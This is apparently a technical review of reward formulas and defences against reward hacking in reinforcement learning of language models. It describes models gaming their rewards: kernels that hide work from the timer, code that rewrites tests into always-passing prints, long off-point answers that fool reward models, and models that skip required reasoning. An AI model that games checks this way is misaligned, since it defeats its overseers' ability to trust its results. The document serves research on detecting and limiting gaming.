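Suppose a baseline kernel takes 100 microseconds (µs), and the hardware can't do the job in less than 50 µs. A model writes four kernels, all with correct outputs. One copies the baseline, and two are real improvements that take 80 and 60 µs. The fourth takes 90 µs but keeps nearly all its work from being timed, so its measured time is 0.1 µs.

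The simplest reward is the speedup, $T_0/T$, where $T_0$ is the baseline's time and $T$ the kernel's. For schedules, He and colleagues reward the improvement as a share of the baseline, $\max(0,\,1-T/T_0)$. For a quantity to be maximized, such as packing density, they divide the improvement by the new value instead, which also keeps the score below 1.

NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench brings in the hardware limit. Lin and colleagues define its SOL score (short for "speed of light") as

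$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{T-T_{\text{limit}}}{T_0-T_{\text{limit}}}}$$

so a kernel at the baseline's speed scores 0.5 and one at the limit scores 1. An incorrect kernel scores 0.

The fourth formula comes from Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, who trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write kernels for AMD processors. For a speedup $s$ of at least 1, the reward for speed is

$$\min\left(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\;1.5\right)$$

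which reaches its cap at a speedup of 4. They add 0.4 if the kernel compiles and 1.0 if its output is correct, so the full reward runs from 0 to 2.9.

| Formula | Copy, 100 µs | Honest, 80 µs | Honest, 60 µs | Faked, 0.1 µs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1,000 |
| Improvement on the baseline | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.999 |
| SOL score | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.833 | Out of range, so audited |
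| AMDKernelVault, speed only | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.50 |

Without the audit, the fake would come first under every formula. It scores 600 times as much as the best honest kernel on speedup, but only 2.5 times as much on improvement. Its intended value on the improvement scale is 0.10, so about 0.90 of its score there is error.

The SOL score stays between 0 and 1 only if no kernel beats the limit. The baseline in this example takes exactly twice as long as the limit, so the SOL score is half the speedup, and the formula gives the fake a score of 500. With a baseline of 90 µs, it would give about −4. Only the range check provides protection here, and a training program that used the formula without it would be as exposed as one that used raw speedup.

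The formulas also differ in how they reward caution. Suppose the model can either copy the baseline or try for the 60 µs kernel, and a failed attempt earns nothing. Under speedup or the SOL score, the attempt earns more on average only if it works more than 60% of the time. Under the full AMDKernelVault reward, the threshold is 87%, because most of that reward is for correctness. Under the improvement formula, a copy earns 0, so the attempt earns more on average if it has any chance of working.

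The improvement formula would therefore have removed the reward for the PyTorch copies in Kevin's early training. But if a weak model's correct kernels are all slower than the baseline, they all get 0, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The SOL score still gives these kernels different rewards, such as 0.25 at 200 µs and 0.125 at 400 µs.

Reward formulas also differ in where they are steepest. Cutting a kernel's time from 100 to 90 µs raises the SOL score by 0.056, while cutting it from 60 to 50 µs raises it by 0.167. The improvement formula gives 0.10 for both. A steeper reward near the limit makes sense because the last few microseconds are usually the hardest to save, and a model might otherwise stop attempting them. But hiding 10 µs of work from the timer there raises the score as much as actually saving 10 µs. The AMDKernelVault formula is nearly flat around the baseline,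 where a false speedup of 5% adds only 0.002. Timing jitter is therefore harmless there, but modest real speedups also add almost nothing.

### What a bound changes in training

Suppose these four kernels form a GRPO group, and we divide by the group's standard deviation as usual. In the last row, the operator gives the fake a score of 0 after the audit.

| Formula | Copy, 100 µs | Honest, 80 µs | Honest, 60 µs | Faked |
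|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Improvement on the baseline | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0.00 | +1.60 |
| AMDKernelVault, full reward | −0.70 | −0.64 | −0.37 | +1.72 |
| SOL score with audit | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.12 | −1.60 |

With raw speedup, the 60 µs kernel and a copy of the baseline get nearly the same advantage. Both bounded formulas restore some of the difference, so the model can keep learning from honest kernels while an exploit is present. But they barely reduce the exploit's own advantage, which is close to 1.73, the maximum in a group of four, and only the audit makes it negative.

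If the honest kernels all tie, the division completely cancels the effect of the bound, as in the earlier group of eight, where the leader's advantage was 2.65 regardless of its margin. Best-of-n selection would also pick the fake kernel under either bounded formula.

How tight the bound is matters a good deal. No honest kernel in this example can be more than twice as fast as the baseline, a speedup that would earn 0.375, but the AMDKernelVault cap lets the fake earn 1.5 for speed. If the operator lowered the cap to a speedup of 2, the fake would earn only as much as a perfect kernel. The 60 µs kernel's advantage would then rise from −0.37 to +0.33, although the fake's would still be 1.48. A cap that is too low hides real progress. Liu, Huang and colleagues describe two kernels that were 5.18 and 9.13 times as fast as their references, and both earned the maximum of 2.9.

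Bounds reduce an exploit's influence much more when the developer drops the division. The fake's reward is then 749 above the group's mean under raw speedup, but only 0.60 above it under the improvement formula and 1.06 under the full AMDKernelVault reward. The two changes work well together because a bound limits the extra influence that an exploit gains without the division.

Liu and colleagues made both changes. They report that training collapsed with the division and recovered without it, but their explanations conflict. In one place they say the division magnified tiny differences in reward, and in another that it shrank advantages to about 0.00000001. GRPO's formula can't produce advantages that small in a group whose rewards really differ, so the first explanation is more plausible. They also found that the exact value of the cap made little difference. Typical speedups during training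 were well below 4, so the cap rarely applied, and this finding is weak evidence of how well a cap restrains an exploit.

### Experiments with rewards that level off

A reward can also flatten gradually instead of stopping at a cap. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested this with continuous scores from a reward model. They took an answer's score $r$, subtracted the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of an answer to the same prompt from the model before reinforcement learning, and used

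$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

as the reward. (By default they averaged this over ten such reference answers, but one worked about as well.) An answer that merely matches the reference earns 0.5. Scoring 2 points above it earns 0.88, 5 points above earns 0.993, and a further 5 points add less than 0.007. The reward is steepest at the start of training and gives the model little reason to chase extreme scores later.

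The rationale for the shape is that high scores are less trustworthy than moderate ones. When the researchers compared the shaped reward with another language model's judgements, the two rose together until the reward reached about 0.8, after which the relationship weakened.

The main experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO is older than GRPO and trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward. The reward model agreed with the preference labels on only about 70% of test pairs, so it had many errors to exploit. After one pass through about 33,000 examples, a language model compared the trained model's answers with its answers from before reinforcement learning, with an adjustment for length.

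| Reward used in training | Win rate after training |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Levelling-off formula | 70.8% |

When the raw score was the reward, the model learned to write long answers that missed the point. In a similar run on other data, a user asked it to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, and it praised the Caribbean's beaches and snorkelling at length instead.

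The second row is the most informative, because clipping also bounds the reward and still failed completely. It probably failed because the upper bound rises with the running mean as the model finds exploits. When Fu and colleagues separately tested fixed ceilings, lower ceilings reduced the gaming. Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum worked for one pass through the data, but the win rate fell during a second pass, while the levelling-off formula held up.

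These effects are large but depend heavily on the training method. When the researchers repeated the comparison between raw and shaped scores on four models with GRPO, the benefit of shaping mostly disappeared. Two models showed little difference, and a third, Qwen3-4B, finished slightly better with the raw score, with a win rate of 84% instead of 81%. Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly benefited. Its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score but only to about 62% with the shaped score, so shaping slowed the gaming but did not stop it.

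Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's lack of a critic, since a critic struggles to predict very large rewards. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributes too. If five answers score −2, 0, 2, 4 and 10 relative to the reference, and the last is an exploit, then without shaping the exploit's advantage is 1.75 and that of the answer at 4 is 0.29. With shaping they are 0.89 and 0.84, so the exploit has almost no edge over the best honest answer. Later in training, though, four answers might all score 4 while the exploit still scores 10. Shaping reduces the gap from 6 points to 0.018, but dividing by the standard deviation then gives the exploit an advantage of 2, the same as without shaping.

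The levelling-off formula also did little to improve the best result reached at any point in training. It mainly kept the model good for longer, which left more time to stop training before the model got worse.

### The physical limit as an alarm

An operator can detect the fake in the first table because 0.1 µs is physically impossible. Lin and colleagues set the minimum runtime at the time needed to do the arithmetic at the processor's top speed or to move the data at the memory's top speed, whichever is longer. The processor in their tests can move 8 terabytes per second, so a kernel that has to move 400 megabytes needs at least 50 µs.

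The alarm misses a false time that stays above the estimated limit of 50 µs. Suppose the fourth kernel takes 80 µs but hides enough work to report 55. Its SOL score is 0.909, compared with 0.833 for a kernel that correctly reports 60 µs, and in the same group of four their advantages are 1.18 and 0.72. If heat or a power cap keeps the real processor below its theoretical speed, the fastest possible time might be 65 µs, and any report between 50 and 65 would then be false and still pass. If the estimated limit is too long, the alarm can flag valid times, which is why Lin and colleagues review the limit as well as the kernel.

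Lin and colleagues favor the SOL score because it correlates more strongly than speedup does (0.98 versus 0.81) with the share of the gap between reference and limit that a kernel closes. But when the baseline is the reference, as it seems to have been in that comparison, the SOL score equals $1/(2-f)$, where $f$ is the share of the gap closed, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed. (They also say that some kernels with a threefold speedup closed less than a fifth of the gap, but by their definition a threefold speedup closes at least two-thirds of it.) A better argument for the SOL score is that speedup alone would make a kernel look excellent if it ran ten times as fast as a naive reference, even if it still took more than ten times as long as the limit.

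Lin and colleagues plan to replace the baseline as better kernels appear, which keeps the benchmark difficult but makes the score more sensitive to errors. If the 60 µs kernel became the new baseline, its score would drop from 0.833 to 0.50. A timing error that made it look 2 µs faster would then add 0.056 to its score instead of 0.029.

Most tasks, including essays marked by a language model, have no limit that anyone can calculate, so this alarm isn't available for them.

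### Credit for part of the work

All these kernel rewards give no credit for speed if the kernel's output is wrong. Without this rule, the quickest way to score well would be to compute nothing. The rule has no effect on the faked kernel, because its output is correct.

Gates also make rewards scarce. Liu, Huang and colleagues calculate that if a model writes a correct kernel 6% of the time, about 61% of groups of eight attempts will tie under a pass/fail reward, leaving the model nothing to learn from. Their reward of 0.4 for compiling gives it something to learn from in many of those groups. But the model may settle for this partial credit, as happened when Baronio and colleagues rewarded kernels just for compiling or running.

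The model seems to have learned more than how to satisfy the compiler. On one set of 184 problems, with three attempts at each, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems with a compiling kernel from 27.7% to 67.9% and the share with a correct one from 10.3% to 33.2%. Correct kernels therefore rose from 37% of the compiling ones to 49%, though many still compiled without working.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model as a judge that compares two long answers and can search Wikipedia or scientific papers before deciding. The main reward was 1 for choosing the better answer and 0 otherwise. They added partial credit of up to 0.5 for using the right search tool, but only if the judge chose the better answer.

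They then trained the judge with other versions of the reward. When it earned the search credit regardless of its verdict, it searched far too much. With no search credit, it hardly searched, gave shorter responses and became less accurate. Doubling the gated credit made no significant difference, with average accuracies of 89.6% and 86.9% for the two weights. Gating the credit therefore mattered more than the size of the credit, at least within this range.

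GRPO's division partly explains why. If every verdict in a group is wrong and the search credit has no gate, the search credit determines the whole update, as the small prediction bonus did in Wang's household tasks. With the gate, an all-wrong group ties at 0 and has no effect. But if every verdict is right, the search credit still determines the update, so the judge can learn to search on questions it could have answered without help. Hu and colleagues don't claim to have eliminated reward hacking. Their base reward was also pass/fail, and a gate on a continuous score needs a threshold, which a model can learn to barely meet.

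### Penalties for known exploits

If a developer knows what an exploit looks like, the formula can subtract something for it. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions. Their prompt told the model to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another, but models sometimes skipped the reasoning and stated the answer straight away, or reasoned outside the tags. The reward was

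$$1.0\,R-0.5\,P_{\text{answer}}-0.3\,P_{\text{structure}}$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in that format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. $P_{\text{answer}}$ measures how closely the reasoning resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and counts only above a threshold. $P_{\text{structure}}$ is a fixed penalty for writing too much before the reasoning begins. The base reward is nearly pass/fail, but the similarity measure makes the total continuous.

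Two 3-billion-parameter models were trained on 1,000 questions, and each was tested on 200 questions from the same source and 200 from another. The table gives the share of responses that broke either rule.

| Model and test questions | Trained without penalties | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same source | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, other source | 45% | 20% |
| Llama, same source | 11% | 6% |
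| Llama, other source | 32% | 36% |

With 200 questions per test, the improvements for Qwen are too large to be chance. The Llama results are much less certain, and the rise from 32% to 36% could easily be noise. But the penalties did not visibly help Llama on unfamiliar questions, and its accuracy there also fell from 20% to 15%. Before any training, Llama had broken the rules on only 3% of the familiar questions, so the penalties reduced a problem that training had created.

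The rates are also hard to interpret because Bin Tarek and Beheshti measured rule-breaking with the same tests that set the penalties. A model that learned to give away the answer in words unlike the stock phrases would avoid the penalty and also be counted as no longer breaking the rules. Ruling this out requires a measure that played no part in training. Their human evaluation came closer to such a measure, and people preferred the penalised Llama model's responses more than five times as often as those of Llama before any fine-tuning. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the rest of the training.

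The size of the penalty also matters. A correct answer whose reasoning has a similarity of 0.8 to a stock phrase loses 0.4 and still earns 0.6, while careful reasoning that ends in a wrong answer earns 0. The exploit can therefore remain worthwhile if skipping the reasoning makes the model right more often or just prevents formatting mistakes. Raising the penalty removes that incentive but increases the harm when the test wrongly flags an honest response. On a continuous score, the penalty must also exceed whatever the exploit can gain, which makes penalties much easier to set when the score is bounded. With raw speedup, a penalty of 100 would leave the faked kernel with 900, whereas with the improvement formula, a penalty of 1 would be enough to put it below every correct kernel.

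## How can gaming be caught and limited during training?

A developer can catch gaming by scoring the same outputs with both the training verifier and a scorer that the policy never trained on. The second scorer can be an oracle reward or a panel of other verifiers. If the training score rises much faster than the second score, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training verifier.

### Comparing two scorers

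Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, recommend scoring the first and last saved versions of a model both ways and reporting

$$\frac{\text{gain in the panel's score}}{\text{gain in the training score}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the panel's score rose as much as the training score, 0 means it did not rise, and a negative ratio means it fell. Suppose the average score of a model's schedules rises from 0.20 to 0.35 in the fast simulator used for training, and from 0.18 to 0.24 in a slower simulator that includes copying time. The ratio is 0.06/0.15 = 0.4. A constant difference between the simulators' scores does not affect the ratio. The ratio is unstable when the training gain is small, so a report should also give both gains.

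Robotics researchers have not yet run this test, but the panel in the rubric study served a similar purpose for language models. The comparison has to be frequent, because models in the arithmetic experiments learned to exploit near misses within about 50 steps. The second scorer also needs to have different weaknesses from the first, since the model that learned to refuse requests got undeservedly high scores from both its training judge and the reference judge.

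### Why accuracy measured before training goes out of date

A fixed verifier can become less accurate during training because training changes the outputs it scores. Wan and colleagues explain this using conformal prediction, a standard way to attach a margin of error to a score. The developer runs the verifier on held-out outputs of known value and picks a margin that covers, say, 90% of the errors. That margin will also cover about 90% of future errors if the future outputs come from the same source as the held-out ones.

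Picking outputs by score is enough to break that condition. In the earlier example, where value and error were both normal with variance 1, a margin of 1.645 covers 90% of the errors on ordinary outputs. But the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average error of 1.77, and the margin covers its error only about 43% of the time. Training also changes what the policy produces, so a developer has to recalculate the margin after each round. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but their guarantees hold only in the long run.

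Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. This evidence is indirect because the study compared different generators rather than one model at different stages of training.

### What the training record can't reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that a monitor can't, in general, detect gaming from the training data without a second scorer. The proof assumes a pass/fail verifier that accepts every correct output and possibly some wrong ones, and a monitor with access to every prompt, output, reward and gradient. The proof compares a case in which all the accepted outputs are correct with one in which some are wrong. The rewards are the same in both cases, so training runs identically and leaves the same record. The monitor must therefore flag gaming equally often in both.

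Even when we know that some accepted outputs are wrong, no method that relies only on the verifier's feedback, including the KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct outputs. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of output, A and B, and only one kind is correct. An update that makes B rarer reduces errors if A is the correct kind, but loses correct outputs if B is the correct kind.

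The proof doesn't rule out using knowledge of the task, such as the physical limit on a kernel's speed. The argument also applies to continuous scores, because the same scores are compatible with many intended values.

### Correcting the policy with audits

An audit is a trustworthy check of whether an accepted output is correct. Let $g$ be the direction in the model's weights that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and $h$ the direction that raises the rate of accepted errors fastest. The simplest correction pushes the weights against $h$. But the same weights produce the correct outputs, so this can make those rarer too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* therefore removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$ and adds

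$$-\lambda\left(h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

to the update, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. To a first approximation, this correction doesn't change the acceptance rate. Every accepted output is either correct or an error, so whatever the correction takes from the errors goes to correct outputs. If it outweighs the reward's push towards errors, errors become rarer and correct outputs more common, which the paper calls selective control. The full guarantee assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every accepted error.

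The digit-replacement experiment tested this under more ordinary conditions. A 0.5-billion-parameter model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, using a lookup table in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 answers. The table shows average results on test prompts over five runs.

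| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Simple correction, all accepted answers audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Selective correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Simple correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Selective correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

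With GRPO alone, correctness fell by 0.95 points for each point that acceptance rose. Both corrections reversed the decline. The selective correction was faster: with full auditing, it reached 85.0% correct after five rounds on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% for the simple one. But the simple correction ended up at least as good, so most of the benefit came from the audits.

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run of 320 answers, instead of about 293. That would still be expensive if each audit needed a doctor. The test conditions were also favourable, because the audits were never wrong and the model already used its one exploit in many of its answers. Random audits would seldom catch a rare exploit. In a simpler simulation with a fixed set of audited outputs, errors stayed common when the set covered only a small share of them.

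### Correcting for known error rates

If a verifier's errors are random and the developer knows how often they occur, arithmetic can remove their average effect. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each pass/fail reward $r$ with

$$\frac{r-\text{false-positive rate}}{J}$$

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, $J$ is 0.7, so the reward for a pass becomes 1.29 and the reward for a fail becomes −0.14. Correct outputs then receive an average reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because shifting or rescaling the rewards doesn't change its advantages. The researchers therefore either drop the division by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of its noise-free value.

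To estimate the error rates, the researchers set aside 20% of the training problems and altered half of the correct answers to make them wrong. With reward models as verifiers, the correction without division added 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points in grade-school mathematics and 0.1 to 1.5 points in coding.

These gains may come simply from strengthening the reward relative to the KL penalty. When one pair of error rates covers the whole dataset and there is no division, the correction just multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, which a developer could do without estimating any error rates. In a test with artificial noise, a Llama model reached 71.0% with the correction but only 65.7% with perfect rewards, so the correction must have done something besides removing noise. Egashira and colleagues describe an earlier correction of this kind as effectively a change in learning rate.

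The method also assumes that errors don't depend on the question or the output. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed on answer keys made from the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. They found no test of either correction against an exploit.

### Better verifiers and closed loopholes

Replacing the verifier often helps less than the new verifier's accuracy suggests. In one project that Gupta and Joshi review, a small model rechecked only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per step by 6%. Another combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. A third verifier was far more accurate than the checker it replaced but added only 0.8 points.

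Those projects mostly corrected wrong rejections, which tend only to slow learning. The gain can be larger when the weaker verifier is a language model. In the Python experiments by Plesner and colleagues, the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier. However, even a much better verifier can't correct a faulty rubric.

Developers can also harden a judge by training it to reject known tricks. In one experiment, this cut the average number of false positives in a GRPO run from 655 to 42 and eliminated all eight collapses that false positives had caused. A new search still found tricks that fooled the hardened judges 9% to 31% of the time, so hardening has to continue as new ones appear.

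A structural check closes one loophole. In a logic task, models were supposed to work out a general rule from labelled examples, but they often just listed the labels. A verifier that tested whether the answer also held for a logically equivalent problem kept the training score close to the true one. The checks on hidden streams and stored outputs in NVIDIA's kernel benchmark similarly block specific exploits of a continuous score. Such checks can be very effective, but someone has to anticipate the exploit and write the checks for each task.

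### Penalising outputs that resemble a shortcut

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used a model's internal activity to recognise gaming. They trained small models on medium and hard programming problems, with 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test. The models could rewrite the testing function. At first they often rewrote it, but their own code failed the rewritten tests. After about 10 steps they mostly tried to solve the problems. After about 25 steps they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that always passed. A developer who saw the gaming fade at step 15 would have wrongly concluded that it was over. On easier problems, one of the two models kept earning rewards honestly and never returned to rewriting the tests.

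To measure how much an output resembled a shortcut, the researchers wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. In one pair, the first sentence proposed closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the second proposed fixing the underlying problem. The average difference in the model's activity between such sentences gave a "shortcut direction". If an output's activity lay $z$ standard deviations above its group's average along this direction, they multiplied its reward by

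$$1-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z}}$$

before computing the advantages. Outputs below the average kept their full reward. The table gives the results for Phi-4-mini, a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Outputs that gamed the tests | Problems solved without access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Access, no defence | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Shortcut direction suppressed while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% |
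| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Reward multiplied as above, $\alpha=2$ | 24.9% | 12.0% |

In three other models, the same method cut gaming from 75–79% to 15–18%. With $\alpha=2$, the multiplier that Wu and Tang call a discount is negative for every above-average output. At $z=1$, a successful hack worth 3.5 becomes −1.6. With $\alpha=1$, the rewards stayed positive and 84.0% of outputs still gamed the tests, so the change of sign probably caused much of the reduction in gaming. An honest solution just above the group's average also loses its whole reward.

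The method requires access to the model's internal activity, while the judge reduced gaming nearly as much using only the outputs. The experiments also covered only one exploit, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that a developer could prevent it more simply by denying the model access to the tests. They found that ordinary training barely changed the shortcut direction, but they report no such check on models trained with the penalty. The penalty could teach those models to game the tests in ways that don't show up in that direction.

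### Occasional steps with an oracle

Egashira and colleagues used an accurate verifier for some training steps and the faulty one for the rest. For exploits that had caused a plateau, using the accurate verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For an exploit that had caused a collapse, the same proportion only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it took the accurate verifier on every second step.

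In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted nearly everything, so training steps that used it had little effect, and the model learned mostly from steps that used the accurate verifier. A model trained this way may still use the exploit where nobody checks for it.

If the oracle costs 20 times as much per output as the ordinary verifier, using it on every tenth step multiplies the total scoring cost by 2.9, and using it on every second step multiplies it by 10.5.

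### Which remedies suit continuous scores

Gupta and Joshi conclude that no study has shown a remedy that handles random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of the studies they review tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each used one task or a few models.

For continuous scores, the kernel and rubric experiments provide the best support for structural checks and stronger judges. Correcting for known error rates doesn't carry over directly to continuous scores, because they have no single false-positive rate. El Mansouri and colleagues converted their reward models' continuous scores to pass/fail before correcting them, but this conversion discards the differences between good outputs. A developer could instead estimate the average intended value at each score, but that estimate would go out of date as the policy changed.

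Oracle steps would still help, but probably less. Continuous scores rarely tie, so steps scored by the faulty verifier could keep rewarding stronger versions of the exploit.

Audits adapt more easily to continuous scores. In the digit experiment, the score error of an accepted answer was either 0 or 1. The researchers divided each error they found by the share of answers they audited and subtracted the result from the reward. The same arithmetic works for an error of any size. If an operator audits a random quarter of schedules, the schedule that scores 0.30 but is worth 0.05 would get a reward of 0.30 − 0.25/0.25 = −0.70 when audited and 0.30 otherwise, which averages to its true worth of 0.05. However, the individual rewards are very noisy, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would distort them. The experiment didn't test this version.

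### What a training report should disclose

Gupta and Joshi and Wan and colleagues both propose lists of quantities to report. For a model trained on a continuous score, the most useful are:

- The gains in the training score and in an independent score, for both the best and the final version of the model.
- The verifier's error on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, broken down by score.
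- The overrated outputs that a deliberate search against the verifier finds.
- The number of training runs and scored outputs behind each result, with results from more than one model family.
- The exact version and settings of the training verifier, and of any separate grader used for the final evaluation. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers.
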